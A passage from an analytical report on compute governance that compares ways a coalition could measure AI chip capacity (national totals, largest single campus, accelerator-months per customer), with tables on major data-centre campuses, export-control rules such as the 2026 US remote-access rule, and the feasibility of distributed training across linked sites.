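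If 3.6 million H100-equivalents were uncovered, the total would be far too large to rule out a frontier training run. At 30% utilisation, they could do about 50 runs of Grok 4's size in nine months. To get the uncovered total below 7,400, the coalition would have to cover more than 99.96% of the world's stock. The total is therefore most useful for showing that small holdouts can't do a frontier run, or for checking a coalition that nearly everyone has joined. Even then, the coalition has to add the holdouts together, because twenty countries with 5,000 chips each have 100,000 between them.

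### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States once tried to limit countries' totals. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, was an export control that restricted who could receive chips but did not require anyone to report customers. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, 19 low-risk destinations could buy advanced chips almost freely, 25 embargoed ones, including China, could buy almost none, and all other countries could buy up to a limit. The rule also restricted how many chips some approved data-centre operators could have in each country and where others could place their computing power, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

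An exporting government can apply such a limit at the point of sale, without knowing what buyers do with the chips. But a limit for each country only caps runs inside one country. Suppose the limit had been 50,000 H100-equivalents, the size of country A's campus. At 30% utilisation, no country at its limit could have completed Grok 4's run within nine months, but two countries could have if they were able to combine their chips. The middle group had about 150 countries, so together they could have had 7.5 million H100-equivalents.

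The limit also worked through licences, which small orders didn't need. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the exemption for these orders was over twice the threshold in the rule that replaced it, which suggests it was more than 24 million TPP, or about 1,500 H100s.

The Diffusion Rule never showed how well country limits work in practice, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in its November 2026 rule on remote access, which states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", The Vanguard USA reported.

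The new rule does not limit a country's total capacity. Its main threshold is reached when one data centre, or a linked group of them, provides 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. A government could apply the rule without knowing how many chips the host country has, but it would have to know much more about the customers.

### The draft agreement and its limit of 16 chips

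Scher and colleagues would bring nearly all of the world's AI chips into monitored facilities. They considered tracking only new chips, which would be easier and would soon cover most of the stock because it grows so quickly. They rejected the idea because the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share. An Epoch AI forecast reported by Satariano and colleagues supports this reasoning. It puts the world's stock at about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, up from about 20 million in August 2026. A coalition that tracked only the new chips would cover 90% of the stock, but at 30% utilisation, 20 million untracked H100-equivalents could still do nearly 300 runs of Grok 4's size in nine months.

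Their draft allows unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. This limit can look absurdly strict, because 16 H100s running in 16-bit at 50% utilisation do 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s and would need nearly 2,000 years for Grok 4's training run. With a limit of 64 H100s, an unmonitored cluster would still need 50 years to match that run, even after a tenfold improvement in methods.

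The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach that limit, or two with 8-bit training. MIRI thinks that even a two-year run would be unprecedented and that others might notice it.

This answer depends on 10^24 being a sensible limit. MIRI accepts that nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would take, which is partly why it chose a low figure. It also expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, with methods improving in the meantime. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would roughly match DeepSeek-V3 after one year and overtake gpt-oss-120B after two.

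The 16-chip limit would have to fall at the same rate, to about five chips after one year and two after the next. Scher and colleagues recognize that the limit would eventually cover ordinary consumer computers, which is one reason their draft also restricts research into better training methods.

The objection has more force against a customer-screening coalition, which bans nothing and mainly wants to know who is training near-frontier models. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would need almost 200 years to complete a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Such a coalition could exempt much larger clusters and lose little, as long as it tracked the total number of exempt chips.

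The draft has a similar weakness, because its 16-chip limit applies to each concentration of chips separately. If three 16-chip clusters could train one model together, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than nine months, assuming 8-bit training at 50% utilisation. Counting total capacity strictly would therefore require a limit on all the small clusters combined.

### Why a percentage can mislead

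Estimates of who has the world's computing power are usually given as percentages, and a coalition might want to set its target the same way. But if it covered 99% of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the 200,000 left uncovered would be nearly three times what Grok 4's training run needs over nine months at 30% utilisation.

The meaning of 1% also changes over time. The table runs to the end of 2028, when the stock would be ten times larger. It assumes that the record resumes growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, and that the computing needed to match Grok 4 falls threefold a year.

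| H100-equivalents | August 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the world's stock | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Needed for a record run in nine months | 70,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Needed to match Grok 4 in nine months | 70,000 | 5,400 |

In 2026, 1% of the total stock of computing capacity is more than enough for a record-size training run. By the end of 2028, 1% would be too little for a record run but about 370 times what a developer needed to match Grok 4. A target of covering 99% of capacity with customer screening would therefore become safer for a coalition worried about record runs, but much less safe for one worried about a fixed level of ability. A coalition that sets its target in H100-equivalents would still have to revise it, but would at least know whether to raise or lower it.

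A percentage also doesn't show how the chips are grouped. Epoch AI's "Other" category mixes dozens of small cloud companies with research laboratories, firms that run their own chips and government-backed projects. If one operator has 200,000 H100-equivalents at one site, a developer could get enough for Grok 4's run with a single contract. If 2,000 firms have 100 each, the developer would have to make deals with at least 700 of them and then use all their chips together to train one model.

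## The case for counting the largest single campus

Country B has four times as many chips as country A, but they count for more only if B's 100 sites can train one model together. Those who favor counting the largest campus don't assume they can. Developers have trained record models on chips that exchange data constantly over a fast network, so a large campus under a single operator can already be used this way. If a hundred operators hold the same chips, someone must first sign the contracts and connect the sites. A holdout with 2% of the world's computing power on one site may therefore matter more than one with 10% scattered across many.

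According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, the conventional wisdom is that large pre-training runs need a single campus. Epoch AI thinks this is wrong, because dedicated fibre-optic cables could join distant sites, but still expects companies to prefer one large campus whenever they can get enough electricity for it. Links between sites add points of failure and engineering work, and a single campus can run any training method, including future ones that need more communication.

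Governments that want their own frontier models also plan computing capacity by site. According to a brief from the European think tank interface, the European Commission has proposed five "AI gigafactories" for frontier models, with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each. It also has a network of 19 smaller "AI factories" for researchers and small companies, with up to 25,000 each. At full size, the 19 would have a total of 475,000, close to the gigafactories' minimum of 500,000, but the Commission does not treat them as a substitute.

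Grok 4 fits the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had about 200,000 H100-equivalents at its Colossus 1 campus in Memphis by February 2025. Grok 4's run took 246 million H100-hours, which would have taken 51 days if the company used all of them. Since August 2024, the capacity of the largest campus has doubled every seven months, a little faster than the nine-month doubling that Epoch AI forecasts for the world's stock of chips.

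### Why chips in one run must exchange data

Training changes a model's parameters in a long series of updates. In the simplest arrangement, which engineers call data parallelism, one update goes like this:

1. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and reads its own share of a batch of text.
2. Each group works out how to change every parameter so that the model would have predicted its text better. The resulting list, with one number per parameter, is called the gradient.
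3. The groups send each other their gradients and average them.
4. Every group makes the same averaged change to its copy, and the next batch begins.

If the groups skipped the third step, their copies would drift apart, and each group would be training a separate model on a fraction of the text.

The gradient has one number for each model parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits per number, has a gradient of 16 trillion bits. Epoch AI calculates that one rack of 72 Nvidia chips can exchange 28.8 trillion bits per second with the rest of its campus, or 400 billion for each chip. The rack could send the whole gradient in about half a second. A business internet connection of 10 billion bits per second would take 27 minutes.

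That delay would recur at every update. DeepSeek-V3's developers used batches of up to 63 million tokens. At that size, a model that reads 15 trillion tokens needs about 238,000 updates, so each can take at most 33 seconds for the run to finish in 90 days. Sending the gradients for all the updates over the internet connection would take 12 years.

Frontier developers also have to split the model itself, which requires more communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains how they do this. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers of the model on different chips, and each chip passes its output to the next. Tensor parallelism splits each matrix multiplication across several chips, which have to combine their results after every one or two multiplications. Developers therefore use tensor parallelism only over the fastest links, such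 as Nvidia's NVLink. The language model Falcon-180B was trained on 4,096 chips that worked as 64 copies of the model, each with eight pipeline stages of eight chips.

A campus network also limits the size of a training run. Epoch AI estimates that, with the hardware and methods it studied, a run above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP could not finish in three months without wasting much of the chips' time. That limit is 40 times the size of Grok 4's run, so a coalition can assume that a well-connected campus can use nearly all its chips on one model.

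### The largest campuses in the world

Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. The five with the most computing power in November 2026 were all in the United States.

| Campus | Owner | Power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
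| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Google Pryor (North) | Google | – | 637,000 |

New Carlisle has the most power but only the third most computing capacity, so megawatts are a poor substitute for H100-equivalents when comparing campuses with different chips.

Much larger campuses are under construction. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects that by 2028 Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW, New Carlisle 1,925 MW, Stargate New Mexico 1,750 MW and Meta's Hyperion 1,632 MW. Colossus 2 should grow to 1,531 MW in 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects that a site in Shackelford County, Texas, which had no capacity yet, will have 4.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. At 30% utilisation, the site could complete Grok 4's training run in under five days.

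A coalition that included the United States would cover all of these, provided its duty extended to companies' in-house computing.

### Campuses that a coalition might not cover

No coalition exists yet, so suppose the United States and its close allies adopt a customer-screening duty based on the data centre's location, while Malaysia, Indonesia, China, India and the Gulf states stay out. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 210,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days at 30% utilisation, so a near-frontier run a tenth that size would need about 21,000. The table gives the share of each campus that these runs would occupy.

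| Campus | Status in November 2026 | Power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Share for a near-frontier run in 90 days | Share for Grok 4's run in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | running | 473 | 584,000 | 4% | 37% |
| Oracle Batam, Indonesia | running | 72 | 84,000 | 26% | too small |
| Huawei Horinger, China | running | 170 | 81,000 | 26% | too small |
| Yotta NM1, India | running, size as of June 2025 | 5.8 | about 5,800 | too small | too small |
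| Stargate UAE, first phase | due December 2026 | 200 | 253,000 | 8% | 85% |
| Stargate UAE, later phase | projected for January 2028 | 1,000 | 2,021,000 | 1% | 11% |
| Meta–Reliance, India | announced | 168 | about 210,000 | 10% | all of it |
| xAI–Humain, Saudi Arabia | announced | 500 or more | about 630,000 | 3% | 34% |

Malaysia has the clearest case of a large campus outside customer-screening rules. Nusajaya, in the state of Johor, ranks fifth in the world by power. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* puts it at 282,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. The projected rise to 584,000 in October is based on the state of four more buildings in April, allowing three months to finish them and three to fill them. Even the January capacity is enough for a training run of Grok 4's size in 90 days. The October capacity would be less than 2% of the world's stock.

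China has about 10% of the world's AI computing power, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia with only 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects the campus to reach 141,000 in early 2028, which would still be too few to complete Grok 4's training run in 90 days. This comparison favours counting the largest single campus, though Epoch AI does not claim to have found every large site, and China may have larger ones.

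Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* lists Oracle as the owner of the campus on Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore. A customer-screening duty that followed American companies abroad would cover that campus. The owner of the chips at Nusajaya is unknown, so outsiders can't tell whether such a duty would apply there.

The United Arab Emirates has the widest gap between announced and operating capacity. SiliconANGLE reported in May 2025 that the Abu Dhabi campus where OpenAI is building would eventually have 5 gigawatts. OpenAI's project accounts for 1 gigawatt of that, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still showed none of it operating in late November 2026. The first 200 megawatts were projected for December, but the page's latest satellite image was a year old.

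The projection for 2028 also seems optimistic. Epoch AI notes that export agreements reportedly allow about 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The first phase would use more than a year's allowance if it consisted of B200s, each worth about 2.25 H100s. Three years' allowance would reach 2 million H100-equivalents only if the chips averaged about three times the speed of a B200.

India has large plans for data centres, but its current campuses are small. Takshashila Institution's *Building India's Data Centres* (2025) puts the country's largest data centre, which belongs to the cloud company Yotta, at 5.8 MW. At roughly 1 kW per H100, that is enough for 5,800 chips, which would take 11 months to complete a near-frontier run. The figure probably covers only part of a site or only AI computing, because Takshashila Institution also estimates India's total data-centre capacity at 1.2 GW, which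 would require more than 200 sites of that size.

Knight Frank's *India Data Centre Market Update* counts more than 8 GW of committed and planned capacity in India but only 322 MW under construction. The plans include campuses of 1 GW each by Google and Adani at Visakhapatnam and by Reliance at Jamnagar, according to Blackridge Research's *List of Top 5 Upcoming Data Centers in India 2026*. iAfrica reports that Meta and Reliance will also build a 168 MW data centre at Jamnagar. If it had as many chips per megawatt as the first phase in the UAE, it could just about complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 90 days. If the 168 MW includes cooling, it would fall short of that but could still easily complete a near-frontier run.

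Saudi Arabia's existing capacity is scattered. Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues count 58 data centres with a total of 290.5 MW in 2024, an average of 5 MW each. A 5 MW site full of H100s would need more than a year for a near-frontier run, though the largest sites may be well above the average. But Humain, a state-owned AI company, and xAI have agreed on a single site of at least 500 MW, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*.

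Smaller campuses could also do a near-frontier run without appearing on any such list. With chips as efficient as those planned for the UAE, 21,000 H100-equivalents need only about 17 MW. Epoch AI looks mainly for sites that will reach 100 MW, though it uses a lower threshold outside the United States. Its list is therefore good evidence of which countries could match a record run, but a country's absence from it is only weak evidence that the country could not do a near-frontier run.

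### Limits on computing speed

A law can apply the campus measure by setting a limit in FLOP/s, because a campus's peak speed depends only on its chips and can be known before anyone trains a model there. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set such a threshold for reporting. It required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data centre, were connected at more than 100 billion bits per second, and could in theory do 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second. The order also required reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as Pistillo and colleagues record.

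The order set a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s but did not name a precision. That limit equals 100,000 H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision and 50,000 at 8-bit. The campus at Batam has 84,000 H100-equivalents, which puts it below the limit at 16-bit but above it at 8-bit, where its capacity is 1.67 × 10^20 operations per second.

The largest campus also reached the order's limit only ten months after Biden signed it. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 became the world's largest campus in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which equals the limit at 16-bit precision. Colossus 2 now has 11 times as many.

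Two 2025 proposals for international agreements have stricter limits, which Koopmanschap and Barten list. One is *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and the other is by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Each sets a computing speed above which an operator needs a licence and a higher speed that no operator may exceed.

| Rule | FLOP/s | H100-equivalents at 16-bit | Time for a near-frontier run at the limit |
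|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, reporting | 10^20 | 100,000 | 19 days |
| *A Narrow Path*, licence | 10^17 | 100 | 53 years |
| *A Narrow Path*, ban | 10^19 | 10,000 | 6 months |
| Aguirre, licence | 10^18 | 1,000 | 5 years |
| Aguirre, ban | 10^20 | 100,000 | 19 days |

Both proposals also ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP and require licences above 10^25. Under Aguirre's limits, a cluster running at the highest legal speed and 30% utilisation would reach the banned total in just over a year, so the speed limit and the ban reinforce each other. Under *A Narrow Path* it would take more than ten years, so the speed limit is by far the stricter rule. Grok 4's training run would be within *A Narrow Path*'s cap on total computing, but a cluster at the speed limit would need over five years to complete it.

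A coalition that wanted to know about any campus able to do a near-frontier run in 90 days would set its limit at about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, between the limits in the two bans. It would also have to say which chips count together. The executive order counted chips together only if they were in one data centre and their network met a minimum speed. Koopmanschap and Barten list the other limits only as processing speeds, and a limit on processing speed measures a campus only if it applies to chips on one site.

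### Many customers on one campus

The main objection to the campus measure is that a building full of chips may serve hundreds of customers, none of whom could train a frontier model there. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a system's location doesn't determine who uses it, since many are available remotely through cloud services. Epoch AI similarly warns that operators can divide the data centres in its ranking among users and run many jobs at once. It also defines a data centre more loosely than the campus argument requires, counting buildings up to about 10 km apart as one site whether or not a network connects them.

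The objection is strong for record runs and for mid-sized campuses, but weak for near-frontier runs on the largest sites. At Nusajaya, the four newest buildings should have about 75,000 H100-equivalents each, so a customer that rented one of them could do a near-frontier run in 26 days, even if no network connected it to the others. With less than a third of the building, the customer could do the same run in 90 days. A 90-day run of Grok 4's size would need three of these buildings with a fast network between them. At Batam or Horinger, even a near-frontier run would need a quarter of the campus.

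Customers of that size exist. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to use about 81,000 H100-equivalents through one cloud company, though not necessarily on one campus. But Semafor's *PIF’s AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity* reports that Humain has sold all its capacity, so a new customer could get no chips there, however large the site.

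Supplier countries can also restrict a campus that the host country does not. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access, with its main threshold of about 750 H100s, lets companies from China and other restricted countries use only a very small part of Nusajaya unless they get a licence. Customers from elsewhere face no such limit, and the rule does not require the operator to report what they train.

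Epoch AI thinks that G42, an Emirati company, will probably own the chips at the UAE campus and that OpenAI will use them. If OpenAI takes the whole campus, the site will be able to train a frontier model, and no Emirati law will require anyone to report it. But the developer would be an American company that a coalition including the United States could question directly. Counting the campus's 253,000 H100-equivalents as a holdout's capability would therefore overstate the danger while OpenAI's lease lasts, and a coalition would have to see the lease to know when it ends.

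## The case for counting the accelerator-months one customer can obtain

Someone who could read the leases at a campus like Nusajaya would know how many chips each customer holds and until when. People who favour counting accelerator-months think a coalition needs to know little else, because they see a training run as an amount of work that a developer can do quickly on many chips or slowly on fewer. They ignore who owns the chips, so a chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft counts as OpenAI's.

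Egan and Heim's screening scheme already sets its threshold by how much computing one customer uses. On this view, a country's total is misleading because it includes chips that operators have promised to other customers. The campus measure doesn't account for how many tenants share the site, and it can miss a customer who rents a modest number of chips for a long time.

### Trading chips for months

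At 30% utilisation and 16-bit precision, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 125,000 accelerator-months. In principle, the customer can split that total between chips and months in any way.

| Length of the run | H100-equivalents at 30% utilisation | H100-equivalents at 50% utilisation | Share of Nusajaya at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 125,000 | 75,000 | 21% |
| 3 months | 42,000 | 25,000 | 7% |
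| 6 months | 21,000 | 12,500 | 4% |
| 12 months | 10,400 | 6,300 | 2% |

At $2 per H100-hour and 30% utilisation, the rent comes to about $180 million whether the customer takes 125,000 chips for a month or 10,400 for a year. The smaller number is probably much easier to rent. It would need only about 8 megawatts, so a coalition that watched only the largest campuses could overlook the run.

Without a time limit, counting accelerator-months would also treat a room with 1,000 chips as a danger, since they would reach the same total in a little over ten years. The measure therefore needs a limit on how many months count.

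### How long a run can usefully last

A slow training run falls behind its competitors. A run of 10^26 FLOP is a fifth the size of Grok 4's, so it counts as near-frontier today. If the record resumes growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, a run of that size will fall below a tenth of the record in just over five months. A developer that took a year to finish it would have a model trained with a twenty-fifth of the record compute.

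Slowness also hurts a developer that only wants to match a fixed level of ability, because it has to choose its methods at the start. Suppose the computing needed for that ability falls by a factor of g each year, and the run would take T months if it began today. If the developer waits w months before starting, it finishes after

w + T / g^(w/12) months

Waiting is worthwhile as long as one month of delay shortens the run by more than a month, which is true whenever T is longer than 12 / ln(g). The break-even run length is about 11 months at a threefold fall each year and about three months at a 60-fold fall. At the threefold rate, a developer facing a two-year run would finish four and a half months sooner by waiting almost nine months and starting with better methods.

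Ageing chips lower the break-even further. If the same money also rents a third more computing each year, g rises from 3 to 4 and the break-even falls to just under nine months. This matches Epoch AI's judgement that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomic, but the match is partly luck because the extra third is a guess.

Hardware failures are a bigger problem for short runs on many chips than for long runs on fewer chips. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, or one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run of 125,000 accelerator-months would have about 1,800 interruptions, however long it took. They would come every 24 minutes if the run used 125,000 chips for a month, and every five hours if it used 10,400 chips for a year.

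The real runs with public evidence are well within these limits. DeepSeek reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, in 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's run took between 90 and 165 days. A coalition that counted up to nine months would allow for a longer run than any of these. Over nine months, one customer would need about 14,000 chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP and about 70,000 for a run the size of Grok 4's.

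### Laws that count the work

Two laws define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to models above 10^26 operations and includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. Under either law, it makes no difference whether the developer used 125,000 chips for a month or 10,400 for a year.

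These laws put the duty on the developer, who knows the total. A cloud operator that had to apply the same thresholds to its customers would need to know several things that its invoices don't show:

- whether a customer used its chips for one run or for many separate jobs;
- the precision and utilisation of the run;
- how much of the run the customer did on its own chips or with other operators;
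- how much computing went into the model before the customer brought it to this operator.

Suppose an operator bills a customer for 40,000 accelerator-months. If the customer trained in 16-bit at 30% utilisation, it used 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but below California's. If it trained in 8-bit at 50% utilisation, it used just over 10^26 FLOP, which is above both thresholds. If it spent the time on reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation, it used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both.

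An operator could avoid the problem by assuming the worst case, 8-bit training at full utilisation, and reporting every customer above about 1,900 accelerator-months for the EU threshold, or 19,000 for California's. This would catch every customer that did its whole run with one operator. But 1,900 accelerator-months cost about $2.8 million at $2 an hour, so the reports would include many companies that had not trained a large model.

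California nearly put such a duty on operators. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer who used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one.

### The American limit on remote access

The US rule of November 2026 sets its limit in chips instead of FLOP. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, published it as an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS attributed the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying they had never seen a BIS rule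 written outside the bureau.

A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, 334 B200s or five Nvidia racks of 72 B200s each are enough to exceed this limit. The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported.

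The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centers as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough, so a cloud company that spreads a customer's work over several buildings has to count those buildings together.

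The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. It also covers some indirect access. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a supplier may need a licence if it has reason to know that a data centre serves a customer from outside these countries who is training models for a Chinese company.

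If a data centre starts providing more than the limit to these companies after receiving its chips, the bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so when the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. WilmerHale points out that the rule makes no exception here for data centres run by American companies. Their exemption covers only the separate licence requirement for chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and it depends on monthly reports from the supplier.

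A supplier must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer, and be able to show it to the bureau. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that even when a sale needs no licence, the supplier must warn the buyer that a later change of use might require one.

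A data centre may exceed the limit if the companies use the computing only for systems that rank or suggest products and content, such as those of online shops and social media. WilmerHale notes that systems that generate new content don't qualify. The supplier also has to file a report with the bureau to use this exemption.

These records come closer to customer screening than anything else the United States now requires of data centres abroad, but they are about the customer's nationality and ownership. An operator with a French or Brazilian customer has to establish that no Chinese company is behind the customer, but need not ask what the customer is training or for how long. The rule is meant to hold back foreign rivals, and *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026), written for the think tank CSIS, likewise discusses it in terms of industry and competition with China.

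The bureau also relies on its 2023 rule, which it now reads as covering any data centre where a company from one of these countries uses more than half of the computing. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia had set operators a similar condition earlier in November, requiring at least 51% of their business to come from non-Chinese companies. A percentage is a poor limit for a large campus, since 49% of the capacity at Nusajaya is about 286,000 H100-equivalents, more than enough for a run of Grok 4's size in 90 days.

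The rule may not remain in its present form. WilmerHale doubts that the bureau has the legal authority for all of it. The bureau had previously advised that selling computing as a service was not subject to export controls, and it had supported a bill that would let it control such sales. Congress has not passed the bill.

### Reactions in Malaysia and in the industry

Amir Hamzah Azizan, the second finance minister of Malaysia, which hosts Nusajaya, told Bloomberg TV that the country would comply, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington to clarify the requirements and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it did, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). By the end of November, his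 deputy had told parliament that the government had directed operators with the most advanced chips to follow the American rule.

Compliance will be hard to check, because Johari's ministry did not have details of the operators' Chinese customers. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the analyst Royce Tan of MBSB Research says that operators never had to disclose their customers before and that confidentiality agreements bind most of them. Colocation operators, which provide the building and power for other companies' machines, may also have little idea who is using the chips inside.

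Malaysia plans to require data centres to report their electricity use and how many chips they import, and the ministry says it will also collect customer information. The electricity and chip figures would help a coalition estimate total capacity and the size of each campus. Counting the accelerator-months one customer can obtain also requires knowing who the customer is and how long its lease runs. The planned data-centre bill will not reach parliament before 2027.

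The industry has worried mostly about lost business. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the rule could take 0.19 percentage points off the country's growth in 2027 in the worst case, if data centres lose six months of operation and developers postpone a quarter of the construction under way. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. In Johor, the property consultant Samuel Tan told The Straits Times (*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026) that investors had become more selective but had not left.

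Lawyers have focused on the threshold. WilmerHale calls it "notably low", and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both the threshold and how the rule adds linked sites together.

### What 12 million TPP allows

At 30% utilisation, 758 H100s do about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. They would pass DeepSeek-V3's training total in five to six months and the EU threshold in about 17 months. A near-frontier run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would take them seven years, or just over two if the customer trained in 8-bit at 50% utilisation. The limit is therefore strict enough to keep a company that stays within it from reaching today's frontier. Some renters were already far above it. Carnegie Endowment (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, mentions a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which would be nearly seven times the limit if they were B200s.

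However, the limit of 12 million TPP caps computing speed, regardless of how long a customer uses the chips. A Chinese company that wants 1,500 H100s for one month takes its data centre over the limit, although it would perform only about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that keeps 750 H100s for a year stays under the limit and performs about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, six times as much.

A cap on speed is easier to apply than a cap on accelerator-months, because the supplier has to know at the time of sale whether it needs a licence. The contract usually states how many chips a customer can use, but months add up only as the customer uses them. A government could get most of the benefit of counting months by multiplying the chips by the length of the lease at signing and adding every renewal. With a limit of 2,300 accelerator-months, or roughly 758 chips for three months, the supplier would need a licence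 for the company with 750 chips for a year but not for the one with 1,500 chips for a month.

The cap will also allow more capable models as training methods improve. In nine months, 758 H100s can do about 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a ninetieth of Grok 4's training run. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, that amount will be enough to train a model as capable as Grok 4 after about four years. If it falls 60-fold a year, that will take little more than one year.

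The rule also counts by data centre, so it doesn't measure what any one customer can obtain. Ten Chinese companies with 100 H100s each at the same site together exceed the limit, although each could do only about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days. A single company's chips at different sites count together only if the sites are linked. The bureau misses more by leaving out unlinked sites if a developer could train one model on chips that are far apart and exchange little data.

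## Whether scattered sites can do the work of one campus

People who count total capacity and people who count the largest campus disagree mainly about how well country B's 100 sites could train one model together. A near-frontier run would take about ten days if the sites together worked as well as a single campus, and more than two and a half years if it had to fit on one site.

Where B falls between these extremes depends on who controls the sites and what connects them. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates chips in several places, and "decentralised" when a community contributes the chips and nobody is in central control. B could be either, or something in between. One company might own all 100 sites and lay fibre between them, or a developer might rent the sites from 100 owners and use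 the buildings' existing connections. The hardest case is many small machines on the public internet.

### Large campuses joined by fibre

Epoch AI has worked out how a single owner could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, next to gas power plants that each have roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. A 4,800 km ring of fibre-optic cable would connect the sites. Together they would have about 3.7 million Nvidia chips and could do 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, 100 times as much as Grok 4's training run used.

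The sites exchange gradients before every update, as groups of chips on one campus do. The design works only if that exchange is quick enough:

1. The run has 1.8 million updates, so each can take at most 4.8 seconds.
2. The exchange may take 5% of that time, or about a quarter of a second.
3. A signal in the fibre needs 0.024 seconds to travel the length of the ring.
4. The model has 72 trillion parameters, so its gradient is about 1.15 × 10^15 bits. A link that carries 6 × 10^15 bits per second sends it in 0.19 seconds.

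The exchange therefore takes about 0.22 seconds. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would last only five days longer than on a single campus.

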